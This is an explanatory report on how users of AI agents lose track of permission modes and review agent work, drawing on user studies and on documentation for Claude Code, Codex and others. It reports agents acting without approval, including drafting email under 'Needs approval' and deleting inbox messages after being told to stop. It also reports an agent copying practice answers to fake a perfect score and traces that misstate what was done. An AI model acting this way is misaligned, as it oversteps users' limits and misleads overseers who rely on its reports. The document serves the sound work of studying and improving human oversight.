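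In the 780G, this kind of learning can be hard to see. The pump bases its automatic doses partly on how much insulin it has recently delivered. Medtronic warns that anyone who has practised pressing the buttons in the past 21 days, without the insulin going into the patient, needs to clear those records before starting SmartGuard. Otherwise the pump may deliver too much or too little insulin. A careful new patient who rehearses with the pump could therefore make it less safe, and the home screen would look the same either way.

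Designers can avoid most of this confusion by letting the system adjust how it presents information but letting only the user change what the controls do. When changing a control's function would help, the system can propose it in words, such as "Make this button open the gripper from now on?", and provide an obvious way to undo it. Accepting the proposal takes an extra press, which is a burden for someone who finds every press difficult. For that person, automatic changes may be worth the confusion they sometimes cause, and the user is in the best position to decide.

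## How do users lose track of what an AI agent is allowed to do?

An AI agent can edit files, run programs, send messages and buy things, so its makers let users limit it with permission modes, which determine what the agent may do without asking. Users lose track of these limits when the mode changes unexpectedly or when its name is misleading about what it allows.

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has six permission modes. It is mainly a tool for people who write software, but they can be non-experts on it too. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the modes, and five of them run roughly from least to most freedom:

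| Mode | What the agent may do without asking | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read files and run approved commands to explore, but not edit the project | Approve or reject the plan |
| Manual | Read files | Approve most edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Also create, edit, move and delete files in the project folder | Approve most other commands, and check the edits afterwards |
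| Auto | Nearly everything, with checks by a second AI model | Set limits, and check the work |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, without those checks | Run the agent only on an isolated system |

The sixth mode is called "don't ask". In this mode, the agent refuses any action that would normally need the user's approval, unless the user has approved it in advance. Users could misread the name as permission for the agent to go ahead without asking.

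The name "Accept edits" is misleading because the mode also lets the agent delete files, which many people would not think of as editing. A line at the bottom of the screen shows "accept edits on", which names the mode but doesn't explain it. "Can edit, move and delete files in this folder without asking" would be clearer.

### When the mode changes

Users can be wrong about the mode from the start of a session if the default has changed. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code by default asked before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic later made auto the starting mode on some subscription plans and then, it reports, on all of them. The change applies to most interactive sessions. Users who had chosen another starting mode in their settings keep it, and everyone else sees a notice the first time the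 new default starts a session in auto mode.

Someone who used Claude Code in the spring and returns in the autumn may miss that notice and expect the agent to ask before it changes anything. In Manual mode, a user who sees no requests can assume that the agent is only reading, but in auto mode it may be changing files and running commands without asking. The user then makes a mode error by doing nothing, like a driver who waits for a warning from a Level 2 system.

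Believing an agent is in auto mode when it is in Manual mode is usually harmless. For example, if auto mode is unavailable, the session starts in Manual mode, and a user who has gone to lunch may return to find the agent still waiting for its first approval.

The mode can also change during a session. When the agent finishes a plan, it offers the user choices such as "Yes, and use auto mode" and "Yes, manually approve edits". With a single answer, the user has to judge the plan and decide how closely to supervise the work. Someone thinking mainly about the plan may pay little attention to the part of the answer that sets the mode.

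The keyboard shortcut for changing modes, Shift+Tab, is another source of mode errors. Pressing it while the agent is planning takes the user out of plan mode, but pressing it after the agent has asked for approval of the plan approves the plan. A user who dislikes the plan and wants to leave plan mode could therefore start the work they meant to prevent. The design passes Andre and Degani's test because the approval request is visible, but a user who presses the keys out of habit may not read the request first.

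Claude Code automatically pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for approval if the second AI model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action Claude Code asks about. This is an indirect mode change, like the one in Degani's cruise control example. A user may think they have only approved one action when they have also told the agent to stop asking about others. The button could say "Allow this and return to auto mode".

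Agents also start helper agents to do part of a task. A programmer can give a helper its own permission mode, but Claude Code ignores that setting when the main session is in auto mode. The helper then follows the same rules as the main agent, and the second model checks its task, its actions and its final report. These checks offer some protection, but a programmer who set the helper to ask before acting would still be wrong about its mode.

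### Settings that reach further than their labels

Michael and Roesner, two computer scientists at the University of Washington, found similar problems in products for a wider public. For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), they tried five commercial agents themselves in May and June 2026, using test accounts. They gave each agent access to an email account or a folder where possible, set it a task under every available setting, and then tried to take the access away.

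The chatbot Claude offers three settings for each action on a connected service: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking. When researchers asked why, the chatbot replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behavior at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. They found no setting that would make the chatbot always ask, so a user who wanted to be sure would have to block the action.

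Although a draft does little damage, the user had chosen the most cautious setting that still allowed the action and had no reason to expect an exception.

In Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer, the problem appeared when a user returned to an old session. New sessions start without the permissions of earlier ones, but old sessions stay in the app's history and keep any access the user granted, such as permission to delete files in a folder. A user who reopens a task from last month may have forgotten what they allowed, and the researchers found no way to withdraw that access within the app.

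OpenAI's agents showed two other differences between a label and what it covers. Codex, its programming agent, can have its actions reviewed automatically. The user can switch this review off at any time, but while it is on it covers every tool in the session, so the user can't leave file edits to it and approve emails personally. When the researchers used ChatGPT as an ordinary chatbot, it asked for approval of every action covered by a permission setting. In its agent mode, which operates a web browser, the researchers found no permission settings, and ChatGPT responded to the same request by opening Gmail without asking.

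To compare these agents with 21 systems that other researchers and developers had proposed, Michael and Roesner divided the handling of permissions into three stages:

| Stage | Least control for the user | Most control for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user states what is allowed | No way to state it | Any rule, even one the user programs |
| The system turns this into working rules | Takes no account of the user's wishes | Uses the user's own rules exactly |
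| The system enforces the rules | Trusts the agent to comply | Asks the user about possible violations |

Between these extremes, some systems let users write rules in ordinary language, and others let them choose from a short list. Either an AI model or conventional software may enforce the rules. Four of the five commercial agents offered a short list. Of the 21 proposals, six accepted rules in ordinary language, and five gave users no way to state rules and instead predicted what they would want.

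The stages help locate the problem with the email draft. The label "Needs approval" was clear, but the chatbot also inferred what the user wanted from their request, and the user could not see this step. Rewording the label would have helped only if it disclosed the exception.

These are two experts' observations of products that change quickly. The walkthrough shows that a careful user could be misled, but not how many users were misled.

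### Instructions that disappear

Many people would find it more natural to tell an agent "ask me before you delete anything" than to look for a setting. Claude Code partly supports this. In auto mode, the second model treats an instruction such as "don't push" (don't send changes to the shared copy of a project) as a reason to block that action until the user lifts the limit in a later message.

But Claude Code doesn't store an instruction such as "don't push" as a rule. Before each decision, the second model has to find it again in the conversation. When a conversation gets too long, the software condenses it, and Anthropic warns that this can remove the message that set the limit. The agent may then be free to push, even though the user never withdrew the instruction and the status line still shows "auto mode on".

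Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to add a "deny" rule in the settings, which applies in every mode. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) also distinguishes instructions, which advise the agent, from permission rules, which the software enforces. Few newcomers would guess that the effect of the same words depends on where they write them. When a user types an instruction that forbids an action, the agent could reduce the risk of confusion by immediately offering to turn it into a rule.

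*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites a magazine article about a widely reported incident. A safety researcher had told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. This account doesn't establish whether the agent had lost the instruction or still had it and failed to follow it. Only losing the instruction would be an indirect mode change.

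### How far the comparison with a cockpit goes

Permission modes resemble cockpit modes. The same command can have different effects depending on the mode, the software sometimes changes mode by itself, and a few words on the screen are the main sign of which mode is active. Fewer automatic mode changes and more informative mode displays should therefore help users of AI agents too.

The comparison with pilots fails when it comes to prediction. A pilot who knows that the aircraft is in open descent, and understands that mode, can work out what it will do, whereas a user who knows that an agent is in "accept edits" mode knows only what it is allowed to do. One programmer gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. The agent had kept to its permissions, so even with perfect mode awareness, the programmer could not have predicted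 the extra changes from its mode alone.

In auto mode, even the limits are hard to predict, because another AI model evaluates many of the actions individually. The user can learn the general policy but can't always predict from it whether an action will be allowed, whereas a pilot can work out when an autopilot will level off.

An agent may also have no single mode to display, because its permissions can differ between tools, folders and sessions, and an instruction in the conversation may add another limit. A label such as "auto" leaves most of this out. A list of what the agent can currently read, change and send would be more useful, if it is short enough for users to read.

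Finally, the rules change faster than most users could relearn them, so a user's mental model can become wrong even if they remember everything they learned. Soldani checked Anthropic's documentation for two editions of the handbook, less than three months apart. Between the two checks, Anthropic added 41 pages and removed 29, leaving 203.

### What experienced users approve

Asking before each action avoids some of this uncertainty, but only if people read the requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who work in software and use AI agents, 14 of them daily, and then surveyed 115 others in similar work. The 107 survey respondents who had noticed permission requests, or were not sure whether they had, also answered questions about how they handled them:

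| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check more carefully if the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |
| Check more carefully if the request is unexpected | 63.6% |

Many respondents seem to save their attention for requests that look risky, which is sensible if they recognize the risky ones. One interviewee described the pressure to click through the rest: "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests.

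The survey relies on people's own reports and did not follow anyone over time. Those who no longer read requests may not realize how careless they have become, so the true share could be higher than a third. Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission requests in Claude Code. This fits with habituation but doesn't prove it, because if 19 out of 20 requests are reasonable, a person who reads every one carefully will approve 95% of them.

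In the survey, 73% of these practitioners said they fully understood what their agents did, while almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. The interviews gave people more room to explain, and several said they understood only what they could see. One said of helper agents that "you can't really perceive" what they are doing. The survey respondents' confidence may therefore reflect little more than familiarity with their agents' visible output.

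About 62% of participants would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrator rights, but 98% were more willing to allow an action if it was read-only. These preferences don't always match the available modes. Some interviewees would not let an agent send changes to a shared project on its own, but Claude Code's auto mode normally allows this without requesting approval. They would have to know that it does to add a rule against it.

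Even a refusal can leave people unsure what they have forbidden. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach complied with the refusals. A single "Deny" button can't distinguish "Don't read this file" from "Don't do anything that needs my password." Salerno and colleagues suggest that agents let users choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach.

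### Letting people write the rules

Rules that users write in advance could spare them many requests and keep their limits in place when the mode changes. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

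One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions, let eight through and passed ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Each person in the third group first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
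|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Requests for excessive actions that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. They answered fewer requests than those who approved everything, but the small amount of time they saved could be due to chance. All three groups allowed nearly all necessary actions.

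The rules offered little protection because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask" and then usually said yes when the assistant asked. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 individually, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The approval rates in the last row exaggerate the difference between the groups. People who wanted to block all access to private information could choose "never" and receive no requests about it, so the requests went to more permissive people. But this can't explain the overall result, because the 39.6% includes everything that "never" rules blocked. For example, 17 of the 35 people with rules let the assistant read their bank transactions, compared with 12 of the 34 who were asked to approve each action.

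Yan can't say why people with rules approved more. Perhaps having just written the rules made them feel protected, so each request seemed less important. People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so how safe users feel is a poor guide to how well a permission system protects them.

Some of these approvals may have been good decisions. The assistant's call to the airport to confirm a flight counted as excessive because nobody had asked for it, but 84% to 100% of the people who received the request approved it, perhaps because they found it helpful. The bank transactions and private messages are better evidence of a problem, though no real data or money was at stake and the session took about 11 minutes.

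The comparison between written rules and approving every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the comparison involving automated review did not. Yan recruited some participants later and put them all in the written-rules group, but the results were similar without them. The automated reviewer in this experiment referred every excessive action to the user, whereas the one in Claude Code normally blocks actions itself. The figures therefore don't show how well Claude Code's auto mode would protect the same people.

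"Ask" leaves the decision to a later moment when the user may be busy, even though it looks like a cautious choice between "allow" and "never". For private information, "never" would have blocked both excessive actions without stopping anything necessary, yet only 10 of the 35 people chose it. They didn't know what the assistant would attempt, and a permanent ban may have seemed too drastic. An interface could make the choice easier by showing examples of what each rule would allow or block, as Yan suggests, and by offering one-time exceptions.

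Yan also suggests that the software propose narrower rules based on what people repeatedly approve, such as allowing messages to one particular person. However, the work of Salerno and colleagues suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Asking the user to confirm the new rule helps only if they read that request more carefully than the earlier ones. For actions that can be undone, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This saves a click but protects only someone who is looking at the screen.

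## What do users catch, and miss, when they review an AI agent's work?

An agent allowed to act without asking can work for minutes or hours, and its user often checks the work only at the end. The user may see the full trace of the agent's steps, a summary of it, or just the result. A full trace can be too long to read, and a summary can leave out the step that went wrong. A user who sees only the result has to judge it by whether it looks right.

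For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, and several said they judged work this way. One would ask for a program, try a few of its functions and carry on without reading the code. Another watched YouTube while the agent worked. A third became more careful only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. The researchers then ran an experiment to see what happens when a mistake is less obvious.

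### Six programs with hidden defects

Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35 used a coding agent to write short Python programs. All knew some Python, and six called themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. Each person did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of them. In another two, it had a fault that made an automatic check fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it was wrong but passed the check.

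Participants had to get a pass before handing in their work, but the instructions warned them that the check covered only basic functions. They could also read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The hidden defects were as follows:

| Program | Hidden defect | People who fixed it | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
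| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's current status | Used the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Used a person's first listed request instead of their earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up what members owe | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

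Overall, people fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. Their confidence hardly varied, although the share of defects they fixed ranged from 8% to 75%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect. Correct and faulty programs looked the same on the screen, since both had passed. This display fails Andre and Degani's test because the user needs to act differently in each case.

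Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The beginner and advanced groups were tiny, so these figures are rough. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Perhaps people learn little about hidden defects from using agents because they never find out about the ones they missed.

### A test that could not fail

One participant ran some test cases and the automatic check, and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". The program for adding up what members owe illustrates the danger. Suppose someone tries these examples:

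| Example | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
| $50 charge and a cancelled $20 charge | $50 | $50 |
| $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

The program gives the right answer on the first two examples whether or not it handles refunds, so only an example with a refund can expose the defect.

Dissanayake and colleagues use three terms to describe the oversight of a person who stops after the first two examples. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked the work, and this person may feel they have been thorough. *Behavioural oversight* is the checking that can be observed, and a log would record two sensible tests. *Effective oversight* is finding and fixing the defect, which this person has not done.

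The researchers traced how far participants got with each of the 71 hidden defects:

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Most of those who failed had tried, but in 23 cases they only did something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the code. An agent that has misunderstood a requirement may write a test that repeats the mistake. In five cases, the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not realize what it meant.

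By contrast, one participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters. They tried it themselves, and the program failed.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairs. When they caught the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably predicted who would catch a defect. People's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat better predictors than their confidence, but mainly when comparing tasks done by the same person.

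After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had performed, which users aren't told in ordinary use. Participants then fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks were better targeted. One participant said the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". No group went without this feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

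Seeing a check fail may also make people more careful, though not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### Does a better trace help?

The programmers could test the agent's work, but someone who asks an agent to research a question may have only the trace to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before, so they were probably better prepared than most of the public.

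In the first study, participants used the ordinary trace, which lists every action with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

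The trace can also be wrong. When one participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes, the trace recorded three items added to the basket, but the basket held only two. The participant read the trace and believed it, and reading it more carefully would not have revealed the error.

The second study compared three shorter ways to present a finished task:

| Display | What it showed | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
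|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps, joined by arrows | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | A short explanation linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | The task's requirements, ticked or not, and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Users did best with the specification but took longest with it. It's hard to know how much of this was due to the display, because each display came with different tasks.

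Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. For the aquarium question, it is reasonable to look up the daily and annual prices and compare them, but the agent can follow this plan with a guessed price. Users can easily miss the guess when a flowchart shows them a clear plan. But participants also found it hard to judge an answer without knowing how the agent had reached it.

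For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore combined the full trace with a specification. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and links to the evidence in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
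| Correct verdicts overall | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence (out of 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display did not help people catch more wrong answers. They scored slightly higher overall with it because they rejected no right answers, compared with two when they used the ordinary trace. The researchers don't report the number of wrong answers caught, but it can be calculated from their published averages.

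With so few participants, the time savings could be due to chance. The largest effect in the study is the rise in confidence among people who accepted wrong answers, and even that is barely distinguishable from chance. It is still worrying, because users who feel more confident may be less likely to check an answer again.

The ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. One participant complained that the agent "just seems like it's 100% confident". Participants could also do the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

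### Finding facts in a long run

Traces get harder to search as agents work for longer. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that divides a run into a feed of actions, a timeline, a list of files and a record of commands. Eight people each answered questions about one recorded run using this interface and about another using the agent's standard dashboard. The runs lasted 19 to 40 minutes.

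Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds on the standard dashboard, and answered 93% correctly, compared with 80%. One person's score of 50% on the standard dashboard accounts for some of the difference in accuracy. Participants saved the most time on questions about what files the agent had produced and how long it had spent on each activity.

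These results are encouraging for anyone who knows what to look for. The participants knew because they had a question to answer and guidance on where to find the information, which a reviewer looking for an unknown error does not have.

One of the recorded runs contained such an error. The agent had to write instructions to help an AI model answer medical questions. It broke the rules of the task by copying the answers to the practice questions into the instructions. With these instructions, the model scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. AgentGUI could help a user find the file quickly, but the user would still have to be suspicious of the perfect score.

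Users can also interrupt an agent in AgentGUI and give it new directions, but Zhao and colleagues did not test how well people do this. They instead tested an automated manager, an AI model that compares the work with the task and sends the agent back if something is missing. With one small model as the agent, the completion rate rose from 44% to 78%. The score counted only whether the expected files existed, so files with errors could still count.

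### Which features help people find errors?

Of the features in these studies, a visible failed check has the best evidence of helping users. Participants readily dealt with faults that made a check fail, but the check had found those faults for them, and they could not finish until it passed. A passed check is much less informative, yet some people took it as proof that the work was correct.

No study has shown that the specification or the better-organized trace helps people find more errors. The specification seems to make people more confident, even when they are wrong, and AgentGUI helps them find facts faster. The list of assumptions looks more promising, because it can reveal a guess hidden in a sensible plan. In the comparison of summaries, two people used the list to find errors, but nobody has tested it separately.

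Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that displays explain what a passed check establishes and which requirements remain untested. Instead of "All checks passed", the billing program could show:

> Charges and cancellations tested. Refunds not tested.

Someone who can't read code can see from this that refunds need attention. For the aquarium question, a useful message would be "Child's price not found. The total uses an estimate." Both messages depend on the software detecting the gap. If the agent never identified refunds as important, it would not list them as untested. Researchers would also have to test whether people act on such messages or soon stop reading them.

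### When reviewing becomes a job

All of these experiments lasted a few hours at most, but some people review AI work every week, and they may lose interest or misunderstand what the job requires.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists with experience marking exams. Each participant had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had marked 82 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Most still began by marking the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found slow and frustrating.

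The task was on paper, with a sample solution and the points next to each answer, much like ordinary marking. One participant said that "because of the formatting of the answers, I reverted to old habits". This resembles a mode error, because marking every answer would be right for an examiner. Only one person is quoted as blaming the layout, though, and the others may have fallen back on marking because they knew how to do it.

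The participants then designed their own interfaces. All four groups sorted or grouped the answers so that an overseer could concentrate on the important ones, such as those from students who had narrowly failed. Two groups replaced the button to accept or reject each answer with a single button to finish the task. This might discourage people from marking everything again, but the researchers did not test the designs or count how many of the AI's mistakes anyone found.

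A later study tried out some interface changes in a real job. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors had to review at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and give feedback on the assistant's behaviour. All were advanced students in computing or related fields. After about two months they found the work repetitive and doubted that it made any difference. The researchers then made six changes, which the tutors used for about three weeks:

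| Change | How it worked out |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing conversations | Tutors valued the control and found the work more varied |
| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Created a sense of community |
| Comments on the tutors' feedback | Welcome, but too infrequent |
| Saving conversations for later | Little discussed, though one tutor saved cases to talk over with colleagues |
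| Messages to students | Allowed more direct help, but students couldn't reply |
| One update to the assistant, based on the tutors' feedback | Gave some sense of impact, but tutors wanted continual updates |

The changes made reviewing less monotonous and less solitary. The tutors still felt cut off from the students and doubted whether their feedback mattered, and a filter can't fix this if nobody acts on the feedback.

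The tutors also disagreed about how the assistant should behave. One realized they had criticized something in one conversation and its opposite in another. An interface can reveal such disagreements, but someone responsible for the assistant has to settle them before it's clear what counts as an error. Users of agents have a similar problem, even when working alone. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough".

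More interesting work might help tutors stay attentive, but Faas and colleagues did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so the study provides no evidence that it improved detection.

### The people missing from these studies

The studies that measured how often people found errors used programmers or employees of a technology firm. The psychologists in the marking workshops were closer to ordinary users because they had hardly any experience with AI marking, but they were experts in the subject. The people who supervised Yan's simulated assistant did not work in software, but they decided on actions one at a time rather than reviewing finished work. None of these studies measured how many errors people who neither program nor regularly use agents catch after an agent has done a task for them, such as booking a holiday or filling in a form.

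Non-experts can't read the code or write a test, so they may do worse than the programmers who missed most of the hidden defects. They may do better on matters they know well. For example, a parent might notice a wrong ticket price that a programmer without children would accept.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 experienced users about different ways in which agents depart from what their users want. The users considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. Those who had experienced a particular failure thought it easier to notice than did those who only considered it plausible. People may learn from experience what to look for, which would put newcomers at a disadvantage. But people can report only the failures they noticed, so the comparison may make experience look more helpful than it is. The survey also recorded only users' opinions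 about how noticeable failures are, and didn't test whether they notice them.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment on websites with dark patterns, which are design tricks that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. Each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. Comparing the two sets of tasks would show whether people miss a trick because they are supervising an agent or would have fallen for it anyway. Researchers could adapt the experiment for newcomers.

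## How can one tell whether an oversight display works?

A tester can't see which mode an overseer believes is active. The tester has to infer it from what the person says, looks at or does, and each of these can mislead. For the Dutch government, which is considering whether to make human factors part of vehicle approval, van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025), in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, reviewed the ways of measuring mode confusion and concluded that no single method captures it fully. The commonest measures have different gaps:

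| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking which mode is active | Whether the person can name the mode | Whether they know what the mode does |
| Freezing a simulation to ask questions | What the person knew at that moment | What they would have done next |
| Eye tracking | Where the person looked, and when | What they took in |
| Behaviour | Whether they did the right thing | Why they did it |
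| Planted fault | Whether they noticed that fault | How they cope when they don't expect a test |
| Self-rated confidence | How sure they feel | Whether they are right |

### Asking people what they know

Asking a driver "Which mode is the car in?" is a poor way to test a display. The question prompts the driver to look for an answer they might not have looked for otherwise, and they can read "Assisted Mode" off the dashboard without knowing that it means they must watch the road. Asking "May you read a message now?" better tests whether the driver understands the mode, because it is harder to answer by reading out a label.

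Kurpiers, Biebl and colleagues (2020), in *Mode Awareness and Automated Driving*, proposed measuring knowledge and behaviour separately. A questionnaire tests the driver's mental model, while eye movements and driving data show how the driver uses it. Van der Ploeg and colleagues consider such combinations more dependable than any one measure, but slow and hard to use on a large scale.

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the tester freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens so that people can't look up the answers, and asks what was happening. Situation awareness is broader than mode awareness and includes knowing about the traffic or the weather, so a tester interested in modes has to ask about them specifically, with questions such as "What would make the car hand back control?"

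*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, identified 38 tools for measuring situation awareness, most of which had little supporting evidence. SAGAT had the most evidence that it measures what it should, but there were concerns about its practicality. It needs a simulator because it freezes the task to question participants, which can't be done in a car on a motorway. After the first freeze, participants know what the tester will ask and may start memorizing the mode display, so their first answers are probably the best guide to ordinary use.

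*Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied brain recordings as an alternative that doesn't interrupt the task. They may show how hard a person is concentrating, but it is difficult to see how they could show that a driver believes the car is in Level 3 when it is in Level 2.

People who know what is going on don't always perform well. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies and found only a moderate association between situation awareness and performance. A tester therefore needs to measure what people do as well as what they know.

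Self-rated confidence is the easiest measure to collect and the easiest to misuse. In the 36-person study of coding agents, for example, people were usually confident even when they had missed the defect. But confidence is informative when the tester also knows whether the person was right. Confident wrong answers are worth counting separately, because a person who is certain, unlike one who is unsure, has no reason to check the display again.

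### Looking without understanding

Mumaw and Billman (2023) argue in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that looking at something doesn't prove that a person has understood it. This limits what eye tracking can show about a display, even though it seems more objective than asking operators. A pilot may look at an instrument while thinking about a holiday or listening to the radio. People who are concentrating on one thing can also miss another in the same place. In one experiment, almost half of the viewers who were following part of the action in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

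Even a pilot who reads the mode correctly may not know how the aircraft will behave in it. In the Boeing 747 eye-tracking experiment, 16 pilots left the aircraft in a mode that would prevent it from descending, and nine of them had looked at the mode indication. A better display might help pilots who didn't take in the mode's name, but those who read it and didn't understand its effect need simpler modes or better training.

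The absence of a glance is stronger evidence than a glance, because a person who never looked at a silent mode display probably doesn't know what it showed, although they may have noticed a large change out of the corner of their eye.

Mumaw and Billman suggest checking whether the person looked, noticed, understood, predicted and acted, to find out which step failed. They think the right action may be the best single measure, because a pilot who changes the mode in time has probably managed all the earlier steps. But they would ask afterwards whether the pilot understood why the change was necessary.

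### Acting correctly without knowing the mode

Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, are more doubtful about what behaviour proves. Their example is a driver who answers a spouse's text message while using a Level 2 system. The driver could be confused or deliberately misusing the system, and the behaviour would look the same.

Correct behaviour is ambiguous too, because a driver who is wrong about the mode may still do the right thing by chance or because the interface prompts them to. Someone who always holds the wheel will behave correctly at Level 2 even if they don't know the car is in Level 2. If the car beeps whenever they let go, they can behave correctly for years and still think the car is monitoring the road.

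Plum and Shi point out that each of these explanations has its own probability, and that testers can take this into account when they choose a measure. Some invented numbers show how much the choice matters. Suppose half of all drivers know that the car is in Level 2. Of those who know, 90% keep their hands on the wheel, and so do 80% of those who don't, out of habit. Among the drivers seen holding the wheel, the share who know the mode is

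0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 53%.

The right action is good evidence of mode awareness when people who are wrong about the mode would rarely take it, but the tester learns almost nothing from it when they would usually take it too. Suppose a car drops out of Level 2, the driver has to press a button to get it back, and half of drivers notice the change. If 80% of those who notice press the button and only 5% of the others do, then 94% of the drivers who press it noticed the change. This explains why Mumaw and Billman rate action highly while Plum and Shi distrust it.

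A tester can plant a fault by putting the system into an unsuitable mode, as Johnson and Pritchett did when they secretly switched it to vertical speed mode, and see whether the overseer corrects it. The fault should change what the machine does as well as what it displays, as theirs did.

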